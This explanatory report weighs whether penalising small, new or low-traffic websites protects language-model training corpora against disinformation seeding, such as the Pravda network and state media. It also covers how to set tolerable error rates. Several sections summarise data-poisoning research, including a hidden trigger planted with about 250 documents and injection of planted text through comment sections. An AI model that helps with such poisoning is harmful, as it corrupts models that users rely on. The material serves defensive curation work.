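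*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models have stored most facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but often fail to recall them directly. If so, better recall could recover some apparently missing knowledge without any change to the corpus. But most curators include Wikipedia, even its obscure pages, so the finding is weak evidence about a fact that appears only on two hobbyists' websites. If the model never encountered that fact, better recall would not help.

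### Why an average score misses the loss

Suppose a developer's test has 10,000 questions, 20 of them about facts as rare as the village well. If a model goes from answering half of those 20 correctly to answering none, its overall score falls by 0.1 percentage points. That is a quarter of the chance variation between seeds in *ReScraper*, so the developer would have no reason to investigate.

The error that developers monitor during training can hide a model's failure to learn rare facts. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary training with a method that saves computing resources by using less precise arithmetic. In an experiment using only the invented biographies, the less precise method made models much worse at facts they had seen one to four times, but the overall error rose by only 0.5%. Half of the words that stated facts were about people who appeared 256 times, and both methods learned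 those facts well.

A model can even lose a whole subject without doing much worse on others. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models scored near chance on medical exams after medical material was deliberately filtered out of their training text, but did not get substantially worse at other subjects. A penalty on small sites would remove text far less selectively, but a developer who doesn't test a subject would be just as unlikely to notice its loss.

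#### What users see

When a model hasn't learned a fact, users may get a confident but made-up answer. When Smith and colleagues asked the smallest Llama model for references on political science, eight of its nine answers were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Other models named real papers but got details wrong, which users are less likely to catch. For very rare subjects, Smith and colleagues recommend having the model look up the answer instead of relying on memory, but that works only if the small site is still online and the search tool can find it.

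#### A test that could detect the loss

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a benchmark built from the pages that a standard quality filter removes. Its designers looked for facts that only a handful of web documents support, then tested whether models could recall them without searching. They focused on cases where reliable sources disagree, so the benchmark also tests whether a model has learned more than one account.

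A curator could use the same approach to test a penalty on small, new or little-visited sites. The curator would write one set of questions from honest pages the penalty would remove and a matching set from pages it would keep, then train several models with the penalty and several without it, and compare their scores on both sets. No published study appears to have done this.

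## How much protection downweighting gives against seeding

Downweighting small, new or low-traffic sites protects best against a campaign that publishes on its own recently registered domains. It protects much less against text that enters a corpus through established sites. A few hundred documents remaining in the corpus may be enough to cause some kinds of harm.

### The kind of campaign a penalty would catch

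The best-known example is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, whose websites automatically translate and repost pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to an IT company in Crimea. DFRLab, a research group that investigates influence operations, counted more than 150 websites and more than 80 languages in *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). In *Pravda Network*, the Georgian fact-checking group Myth Detector counted 5,089,708 articles by August 8, 2025.

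A traffic rule seems well suited to this network. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigators who concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to flood language models' training data, not to reach human readers. Sites that don't seek readers probably have few, so a traffic rule could downweight them before anyone had identified their owner, whereas a blocklist can only cover sites already exposed.

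More such sites may appear. Zaikova's summary of a *Bloomberg* report describes 73 internal documents, dated 2023 to 2026, from the Russian organization Social Design Agency. They include plans for websites that imitate encyclopedias, news outlets and think tanks to promote Russian narratives in search engines and language models. An age rule would catch any of these sites launched on a new domain.

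The Pravda network also shows how these advantages can fade. It has published roughly 34,000 articles per site, so a rule against sites with few pages would miss it. The sites that VIGINUM exposed in early 2024 are now well over two years old, so they would pass a two-year minimum age. A curator can instead block them by name, without losing any honest sites, because DFRLab's public dashboard, *The Pravda Network*, tracks the sites that the Finnish company Check First has detected. A penalty therefore adds protection only against campaigns that nobody has exposed yet.

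### Whether models repeat the claims

In a 2025 NewsGuard audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a newer test, commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), of two models on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. The table's last row is calculated from the first two.

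| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Share of those that presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Share of all answers that presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

The questions were chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage, so the rates should be much lower in ordinary use. The answers were also inconsistent. When Mistral Large was asked eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, some answers reported no evidence of it and others stated it as fact.

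InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a lower rate for a different Russian operation. The think tank Demos analyzed 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported or amplified the operation's claims, while 52% directly refuted them.

None of this shows that planted text in a training corpus caused the answers. The models in GDI's test searched the web, and downweighting a site in training does not stop a search tool from finding it. GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's search results. The block reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other), and the sample was too small to show whether blocking helped. A researcher could isolate the effect of training text by asking the same questions with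 search turned off.

### When the number of surviving documents matters

Some attacks need only a fixed number of documents, no matter how large the corpus is. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

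Against such an attack, a curator needs to know how many planted documents will get past the defense:

survivors = N × (1 − R)

If a campaign plants 10,000 documents and the filter removes 95% of them (its recall), 500 remain, twice the 250 that the attack needs. Recall must exceed 97.5% to leave fewer than 250.

| Planted documents | Left at 95% recall | Recall must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 75% |
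| 10,000 | 500 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 99.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99.975% |

At 95% recall, a campaign has to publish 20 times as much to get the same number of documents through. That is a real obstacle if each document requires human work or a new domain, but a small one if a language model writes the text and a single site can hold thousands of pages.

These figures assume that the curator removes every document the filter catches. If the curator gives each one a weight of w instead, the expected number left is:

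survivors = N × (1 − R + R × w)

With 95% recall and a weight of 0.25, about 2,875 of the 10,000 documents remain. Even a filter that caught them all would leave 2,500, and it would need a weight under 0.025, which is close to removal, to leave fewer than 250. The mild downweighting that harms honest sites least therefore gives little protection against a hidden trigger.

Recall over sites can also be misleading. Suppose the 10,000 documents are on 100 sites and the penalty catches 95 of the sites. If the other five sites hold 3,000 of the documents, then 3,000 remain, not the 500 you would expect from 95% recall.

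The penalty needs less recall if other parts of the pipeline also remove planted documents. If ordinary filters had already discarded 90% of them, only 1,000 would remain, and the penalty would need just over 75% recall. A curator should therefore measure recall for the whole pipeline. Requiring 97.5% from the penalty alone could remove many more honest sites than necessary. "How to choose a tolerable error rate" discusses this tradeoff.

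The figure of 250 is not a threshold for every kind of seeding. A nonsense trigger has no competition because honest pages don't contain it, whereas a false claim about a real event may have to compete with thousands of accurate pages.

### When the share of the text matters

When honest pages contradict a claim, the planted share of the relevant text also matters. In the hypothetical cases below, a campaign plants 10,000 pages about each question, and the penalty removes 95% of them. It also removes 10% of the honest pages about the first two questions and half of those about the obscure question, because more of those are on small sites.

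| Question | Honest pages, before and after | Planted pages, before and after | Planted share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely covered | 100,000 → 90,000 | 10,000 → 500 | 9% → 0.6% |
| Moderately covered | 1,000 → 900 | 10,000 → 500 | 91% → 36% |
| Obscure | 20 → 10 | 10,000 → 500 | 99.8% → 98% |

The penalty makes a large difference for the moderately covered question and almost none for the obscure one, even though its recall is the same for both. GDI tested obscure questions, and a campaign has good reason to choose them.

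Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text it takes to change a model's preferences. They trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They tested each model on new sentences favoring the same company, paired with copies that swapped the two names, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the version with the planted preference. Models trained without the passages did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the passages added at each share of the training tokens.

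| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

For the largest model, cutting the planted share from 0.1% to 0.01% made almost no difference. Cutting it to 0.001%, as a filter with 99% recall would, still left a shift of 11.2 points. The same cut worked much better for the smallest model, where the shift fell from 18.6 points to 3.0.

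Part of the reason is that the larger models trained on more text. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a given percentage meant 20 times as many planted tokens for the largest model as for the smallest. At 0.01%, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, a tenth of that share, the largest trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points. These results fit an effect that depends on the number of planted tokens at least as well as one that depends on their share. If the number is what matters, a developer can't rely on a huge corpus to dilute planted text on subjects that other pages rarely discuss.

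Post-training, which here meant further training on ordinary chat and safety examples, removed most of the effect in the larger models. Afterward, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's shift was between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three planted shares. Graf and colleagues had only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so gaps that small could be chance. In this experiment, post-training reduced the shift more than removing 99% of the planted text did. But commercial models are hundreds of times larger, and their developers can't count on the same result for every kind of claim. Before post-training, developers can also add text instead of removing it. For text about AI itself, adding descriptions of well-behaved AI worked better than filtering (see "Critical and dissenting writing about AI").

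Graf and colleagues also tested having a language model rewrite web pages before training, as some developers already do. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Rewriting could therefore help against hidden triggers without penalizing any site, but is a weaker defense against ordinary falsehoods.

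### Planted text on established sites

Planted text doesn't have to be on a site that the campaign owns. Many websites publish comments from visitors, and a crawler may collect those comments along with the page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this route could work by multiplying three measurements:

- 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl had a comment section
- 71.9% of the comments on such pages survived text extraction
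- 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3

About 0.13% of crawled pages could carry outside text into a corpus through comments. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus, but the comparison still shows that comments are not a negligible source.

The 0.13% measures the opportunity to plant text. It doesn't show that anyone has done so, and some of the sites have moderators or block automated posts. The researchers simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, and they tested only one developer's filters. They also found that advertisements were not a workable route, because their text did not appear in the crawled pages.

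Downweighting small sites would block some seeding through comments, since many pages with comment sections run on WordPress, which is popular with small blogs. But the curator would also lose the bloggers' own writing, and comments on large, old sites would remain. Removing comments during text extraction would get rid of them on small and large sites alike and keep the blog posts.

Other people can also repeat a campaign's claims on established sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes cited the network's domains. If a Wikipedia editor repeats a false claim from one of these domains, downweighting that domain doesn't affect the copy on Wikipedia. The citation could also help the original site. If Common Crawl's map of links includes the link from Wikipedia, which is in the core of the web,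 that one link is enough to give the cited domain a high harmonic centrality.

False stories can also start on legitimate sites. In February 2026, twenty of the network's sites posted a story about a phone call in which Ukraine's president supposedly told Belgium's prime minister that the front was collapsing. DFRLab concluded that the call probably never happened. The posts cited an article on the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian entertainment station. A penalty that removed the network's copies could leave the original in place. A stricter one might remove the station's whole website, including its honest pages.

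#### Age and links are for sale

Anyone can buy an old domain, and may get its incoming links too. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attackers could plant text by buying expired domains that published datasets still pointed to. Loth and colleagues' age score gives a domain registered in 2006 the maximum of 1, regardless of who owns it today.

RT, a Russian state broadcaster under European Union sanctions, registered a second domain in March 2022. The domain copies RT's main website and stays available where internet providers block the original. In December 2026 its age score is about 0.24, while the Grainger County Journal, the Tennessee start-up from "New sites and independent publishers", gets about 0.09. The Journal can raise its score only by waiting or by buying an older domain that it doesn't otherwise need.

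### State media are established sources

Governments can influence a corpus openly through their own news outlets, which are often old, well linked and free to read. A penalty on small, new or little-visited sites would leave these outlets in the corpus.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in China. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with two collections of state-coordinated news, one of 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and one of 198,872 articles from an app that promotes official ideology. More than 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, reaching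 almost 24% for one search term.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model by further training Llama 2, an older open model, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages had a weaker effect, as did training on other state-controlled news on similar subjects. This is good evidence that the wording of scripted news matters. But Llama 2 had originally been trained on relatively little Chinese, so the same articles might have less influence on a model trained on more Chinese text.

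Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favorable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. In a comparison of 37 countries, models gave relatively more favorable answers in the national language where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

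The comparison between countries is a correlation with other possible explanations, such as censorship and fear making ordinary people's writing more favorable too. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been unintentional, in which case it isn't seeding. But a slanted answer is just as bad for the user when nobody intended it, and governments that notice the effect have a reason to pursue it deliberately.

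Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so blocking those domains would miss most of the copies. A penalty on small sites might catch some of them, but the study doesn't break down the other 88% by site size or traffic. If those documents are mostly on large platforms, the penalty would have little effect.

#### How removing independent sites could raise the state's share

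*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb2, using a broad definition that includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. These outlets supplied 17.8% of the 166,000 Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, but only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, because there is so much other Chinese text.

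A high share of state media isn't always a sign of propaganda. State media supplied 6.8% of the Māori pages and 6.4% of the Scottish Gaelic pages, all from outlets the study classifies as editorially independent. Among the Uyghur state media pages, 58.5% came from outlets labeled as government-controlled and the rest had no label. The "controlled" label also covers broadcasters funded by the US government, so the 17.8% doesn't measure Chinese government text.

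If a penalty removes other sites but keeps state media, the state's share rises. The table applies the formula for filtered shares from "What the model and its users lose" to invented removal rates, assuming every state media page stays.

| Language | Share now | Penalty removes half of other pages | Penalty removes 80% of other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 30% | 52% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 14% | 30% |
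| Chinese | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

The harsher penalty would make state media the majority of the Uyghur corpus even if no government published anything more, but it would have little effect in Chinese. The actual change in state media's share depends on how many of the other pages are on large sites, such as Wikipedia, that the penalty would also keep.

A penalty could also do the most good in small languages. Graf and colleagues point out that a campaign may be able to saturate the web more easily in a language with little text. If 10,000 planted pages were added to the 166,000 in the Uyghur corpus, they would make up 5.7% of the total, and a penalty with 95% recall would cut that to about 0.3%. A curator of a small language may therefore have to choose between exposure to outside campaigns and greater dependence on governments. But the Uyghur corpus is small enough that people who read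 the language could check many of the sites themselves.

Publishers' own choices have changed the balance between controlled and independent state media in English. In FineWeb, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent outlets opting out of web crawling. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, so the shift matters mainly for subjects that few other sources cover.

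Li and colleagues also asked four older models which country owned various disputed territories, and supplied state media articles through a search tool. The answers varied less between languages when the articles came from every country with a claim than when they came only from the country associated with the question's language. But the answers based on every country's articles also agreed less often with Wikipedia. A wider range of sources made the models more consistent but not more accurate, at least when every source was a government with a stake in the answer.

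### Filtering by source and topic instead

Bergmanis and colleagues at the Latvian company Tilde tried to keep state propaganda out of TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages, without using a site's size, age or traffic. They believe nobody had filtered training data this way before. They examined the 300 most common domains in each language, so they focused on the large sites that a penalty on small ones would spare.

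They first used blocklists to remove particular domains in every language, including known sources of disinformation, the Pravda network, and outlets restricted under European Union law. They describe removing the restricted outlets as a legal obligation rather than an editorial choice.

The developers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics by which words tended to appear together. They deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

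Bergmanis and colleagues give two reasons for treating Russian differently: the scale of the Russian state's online propaganda, and Russian laws that punish dissent on some of these subjects. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 widened the restrictions on speech about LGBT subjects. They argue that Russian web text on these topics is one-sided because the law suppresses other views, and that a model trained on it could learn the permitted views as if people had freely agreed on them.

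This is a stronger argument for removing state outlets than for removing whole topics. A topic filter groups documents by subject, whatever position they take, so it could group an exiled journalist's report on the war with a state news agency's. It could also delete a support forum for gay Russians or a family's account of Soviet repression. The training data would then lose some of the Russian writing that people silenced by law at home had managed to publish anyway. The model could still learn about these subjects from text in other languages, but it would have fewer accounts by Russian speakers themselves.

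The developers did not measure whether the filter worked, because training a second model without it would have cost too much. They also ran no systematic tests for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for most of the model's languages. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda, and that such strict filtering may have removed social and cultural nuances found in forums and similar sources. A cheaper check would be to train two small models, one with the deleted topics and one without, and ask both in Russian about the war. Native speakers could also read a random sample of the deleted documents and count how many repeated the state's position.

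## How to choose a tolerable error rate

A false positive rate is hard to judge by itself. Losing 5% of honest sites might be well worth it if that stops a serious attack, but it could do far more harm than good if hardly any sites in the pool are seeded.

### The rule for a single site

Suppose a site has probability p of being seeded. Admitting a seeded site does harm H, and excluding an honest one causes a loss L, both in the same unit. On average, admitting the site costs pH and excluding it costs (1 − p)L. Exclusion is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to:

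exclude when p > L / (L + H)

If H is 20 times L, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the curator would drop even a site that is 95% likely to be honest. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes a similar case, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

In that example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it was fraudulent and loses $20 if it wasn't. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A curator's H can likewise vary between sites, since a site with thousands of pages on an obscure question could do far more harm than one with five pages of recipes.

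Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A curator might count L as a cost of excluding an honest site and again as a benefit of admitting it. That would double L in the formula and raise the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%. Comparing every outcome with a corpus that lacks the site is safer, because exclusion then changes nothing and admission either gains L or loses H.

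Nobody appears to have measured H or L for websites, so their ratio is a judgment. Medical researchers infer such judgments from the risks people will accept. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a curator who would drop a site at a 1% chance of seeding is treating keeping a seeded site as 99 times as bad as losing an honest one, while one who would wait until the chance reached 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad.

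### A million small new sites

In this invented example, a pool contains one million small new sites, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are seeded and 995,000 are honest. The curator can drop every site or use a detector with 90% recall. The table includes two versions of the detector with different false positive rates.

| Option | Seeded sites removed | Honest sites removed | Honest sites lost per seeded site removed |
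|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every site | 5,000 | 995,000 | 199 |
| Detector with a 5% false positive rate | 4,500 | 49,750 | 11.1 |
| Detector with a 0.5% false positive rate | 4,500 | 4,975 | 1.1 |

The last column also gives the ratio of H to L at which each option breaks even with doing nothing. If H is 20 times L, both detectors are worth using, but dropping every site would do about ten times as much damage as leaving them all in.

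If a detector is available, a ratio above 199 isn't enough to justify dropping every site. Compared with using the detector that has a 5% false positive rate, dropping every site catches only 500 more seeded sites and loses another 945,250 honest ones. That is about 1,890 honest sites for each extra seeded one, so H would have to be at least about 1,890 times L.

Decision curve analysis, the medical method behind the biopsy example, compares options across a range of ratios. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives its formula for net benefit. Applied to websites and multiplied by the number of sites, it becomes:

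net benefit = seeded sites removed − honest sites removed × L/H

A net benefit of 3,505 is as good as removing 3,505 seeded sites without losing any honest ones.

| H divided by L | Drop every site | Detector, 5% false positives | Detector, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −194,000 | −5,450 | 3,505 |
| 20 | −44,750 | 2,013 | 4,251 |
| 100 | −4,950 | 4,003 | 4,450 |
| 2,000 | 4,503 | 4,475 | 4,498 |

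The more precise detector is the best choice at every ratio from about 1.1 to 1,980, so two curators could disagree strongly about how dangerous seeding is and still choose the same detector.

#### The highest false positive rate worth accepting

For a base rate b and recall R, a detector does more good than harm only if its false positive rate is below this limit:

limit = b / (1 − b) × R × H/L

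With 90% recall and H at 20 times L, the tolerable error rate is 9.0% if 0.5% of sites are seeded, but 0.9% if only 0.05% are. A tenfold mistake about the base rate therefore leads to a tenfold mistake about the tolerable error rate. No good estimate of the base rate exists, so a curator should try several values and see whether the decision changes.

The base rate also affects how to read a detector's confidence scores. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of good and bad examples. Suppose such a detector gives a site a 90% chance of being seeded, or odds of 9 to 1. In a pool where 0.5% of sites are seeded, the correct odds are 9 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.045 to 1. The site's real chance of being seeded is 4.3%, just below the 4.8% threshold, so the curator should keep it.

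This correction follows from a theorem that Elkan proves. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate for the training mix and that seeded and honest sites in the pool each resemble their counterparts in the training data. A campaign that studies the detector can make the second assumption false by changing what its sites look like.

### When H and L are not constant

Some attacks need a minimum number of documents, such as the hidden trigger that took about 250. If a campaign has 10 sites with 40 documents each, removing three sites leaves 280 documents, which is still enough for the attack to work. Removing a fourth leaves 240 and stops the attack. Removing the other six adds no protection, so no single value of H describes all ten sites.

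The curator has to estimate how much a whole policy reduces the chance of a successful attack. Suppose an attack works only if at least seven of its sites get past a detector with 90% recall, and the detector catches or misses each site independently. An attack with ten sites has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, while one with 100 sites has an 88% chance. The detector removes the same number of honest sites in both cases, but it almost eliminates the smaller threat and barely reduces the larger one.

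Assuming independence is generous, because a campaign's sites may share a template, and the detector could then catch or miss all of them together. In that case, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time at either size.

L also changes, because losing one of a community's sites matters more when it has few others. Suppose the total value of a community's sites grows as the square root of their number. If H is 1 in the same unit, the exclusion threshold varies a lot:

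| Sites the community has | Loss from removing one | Exclude if the chance of seeding is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% |

A curator who uses the 4.8% threshold for everyone will therefore exclude many sites that should be kept. Judging a community's sites one at a time also understates the loss from removing them all. Removing one of four sites loses only about 0.27 because the other three can largely replace it, and four such losses add up to 1.07. Removing all four loses 2, the community's entire value.

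### When partial weight is better than removal

If value and harm are both proportional to a site's weight w, the expected value of including the site is:

w × [(1 − p)L − pH]

The part in brackets doesn't depend on w, so a partial weight is never better than both 0 and 1. The best weight is 1 if that part is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The answer changes if a site's first few pages are worth more than its later ones, for example because later pages repeat the same information. Suppose the value of an honest site grows as the square root of its weight, while harm stays proportional:

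expected value = (1 − p)L√w − pHw

This is highest where its slope is zero, so (1 − p)L / (2√w) = pH. Solving for w gives:

w = [(1 − p)L / (2pH)]², or 1 if the result is greater than 1

The table compares this weight with the all-or-nothing rule when H is 20 times L.

| Chance the site is seeded | All-or-nothing weight | Best partial weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.23 |
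| 10% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.01 |

At a 5% chance of seeding and a weight of 0.23, an honest site keeps almost half its value and a seeded one does 23% of its harm. The two rules differ most near the 4.8% threshold, where a tiny change in the estimated chance moves a site from full inclusion to removal under the all-or-nothing rule. Because these estimates are rough, partial weights have a practical advantage.

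The curator gets the benefit only by keeping about 23% of each site's pages. If the curator instead keeps every page from a randomly chosen 23% of sites, the average value is again proportional to w, so the answer is all or nothing.

The square root is also only an assumption. It seems reasonable for a blog with 500 overlapping posts about gardening, but it is probably wrong for a fact that appears on six pages, since a model trained on only one or two of them may not learn it at all. Partial weights work best when a site's pages overlap a lot and the threat is a false claim that gains influence gradually as more copies appear, rather than a hidden trigger that needs only a fixed number of documents.

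### Dividing the errors between groups

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one community. Suppose 10,000 of the 995,000 honest sites in the earlier example belong to one community, and the detector wrongly drops 15% of them but only 4.9% of the others. The overall rate is still 5%, but the community loses 1,500 sites instead of the 500 it would lose at the average rate. Audits of text filters have found gaps between dialects and groups, so differences like this are plausible.

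A more lenient setting for the community would remove fewer of its honest sites but miss more seeded ones. The invented figures below show this tradeoff with either 50 or 500 seeded sites in the community's part of the pool. Total cost is in units of L, and H is 20 times L.

| Setting for the community | Honest sites lost | Total cost with 50 seeded sites | Total cost with 500 seeded sites |
|---|---|---|---|
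| 15% false positives, 90% recall | 1,500 | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| 10% false positives, 80% recall | 1,000 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| 5% false positives, 60% recall | 500 | 900 | 4,500 |

One policy is to require about the same false positive rate for every group, which here means the 5% setting. This is appealing because the owner of an honest site faces the same risk whichever community the site belongs to. But a curator could also meet this requirement by raising everyone else's rate to 15%, which would remove another 99,500 honest sites without saving any in the community.

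A ceiling, such as 10% for the worst-off group, avoids this perverse result because it gives the curator no reason to treat other groups worse. It is harder to defend against attackers, though, because they can imitate a community's sites once they learn that it gets the lenient setting. The curator also has to decide which groups count, and if the groups are narrow enough, one of them will exceed the ceiling by chance.

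The curator could instead choose the setting with the lowest total harm, counting harm to users as well as losses to site owners. With only 50 seeded sites, that is also the 5% setting. With 500, it is the 15% setting, so the community's honest writers lose the most because someone else targeted them. This method also treats every honest site as equally valuable, which is wrong for a community with few sites left.

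Minimizing total cost under a ceiling seems the most defensible compromise, because the curator can see how much the protection adds to the total. In the heavily targeted case, a 10% ceiling saves 500 of the community's honest sites, lets in 50 more seeded ones, and raises the total cost by 500L. Somebody who thinks that increase is too high can argue about a specific number instead of about fairness in general.

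### How many sites to audit

To estimate a false positive rate, an auditor takes a random sample of sites that people have confirmed are honest, runs the defense on them, and counts how many it penalizes. If it penalizes none, the true rate could still be above zero. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for the highest rate consistent with such a result:

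upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

Here n is the sample size, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The formula follows from the chance that a defense with error rate r makes no mistakes on n sites, which is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 sites, the upper limit is 0.99%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, is to divide 3 by n.

| Limit to confirm at 95% confidence | Honest sites needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
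| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no patient in a small drug trial had a particular side effect. The same warning applies to a filter that makes no mistakes on 20 blogs.

Each group that the curator wants to protect needs its own sample of about 300 sites. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works within subgroups such as age and gender. Ten communities would therefore need about 3,000 sites. A sample of 300 spread across all ten would include only about 30 from each, and even with no errors among those 30, a community's error rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

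Testing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. If all ten groups had a true error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one would pass a 299-site audit would be about 40%. Raising the sample to 528 sites per group would lower that chance to about 5%.

A zero-error audit can fail a good defense too. If the true false positive rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the defense has only a 22% chance of making no mistakes on 300 sites. If the auditor checks 473 sites instead, they can allow one error and still have the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance, since adding sites after each failure until the defense passes would invalidate the result.

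Comparing false positive rates between groups requires a different calculation. By the usual formula, an audit needs about 140 honest sites per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 15%, and about 8,200 per group for a difference between 5% and 6%. An audit of 300 sites per group would therefore probably reveal the large gap in the invented example but be nearly useless for detecting a gap of one percentage point.

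These figures assume that the sites are independent. Three hundred blogs that share a hosting platform and template may provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated sites. If a community has only 20 sites, it makes sense to check them all.

### Tolerances in other fields

#### Email spam filters

Makers of spam filters have faced a similar tradeoff for decades, and they now accept very few false positives. Somanchi (2015) reported in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t* that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to Gmail users' spam folders. At that rate, the curator in the earlier example would lose about 500 of the 995,000 honest sites.

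*VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) applies a similarly strict standard. It reports results for 11 products on 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate emails and 53 newsletters. To earn the top award, a product must catch at least 99.5% of the spam, block none of the legitimate emails, and stay within limits on delays and blocked newsletters. Eight products earned it. Assuming the emails are a representative random sample, Carter and Woolson's formula gives 95% confidence only that each of these products has a false positive rate below about 0.25%.

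The ordinary award uses a score, which must be at least 98:

score = percentage of spam caught − 5 × false positive percentage

A product that catches all the spam can therefore have a false positive rate of at most 0.4%. The formula weights the rate of lost emails five times as heavily as the rate of missed spam. Because the test has far fewer legitimate emails than spam messages, each legitimate email lost lowers the score as much as about 410 missed spam messages.

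The same formula would be lenient about false positives if applied to the million websites, even though a curator might copy it because it is strict about them. Honest sites outnumber seeded ones by 199 to 1, so losing one honest site barely changes the false positive rate. Missing one seeded site would count as much as losing about 40 honest ones.

The reasoning behind the tolerances transfers better than the numbers. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, chose thresholds according to what happens to a blocked message:

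| What happens to a blocked message | Cost of blocking a legitimate message, compared with missing spam | Block if the chance of spam is above |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes it | 999 times | 99.9% |
| The filter returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address | 9 times | 90% |
| The filter only marks it as possible spam | Equal | 50% |

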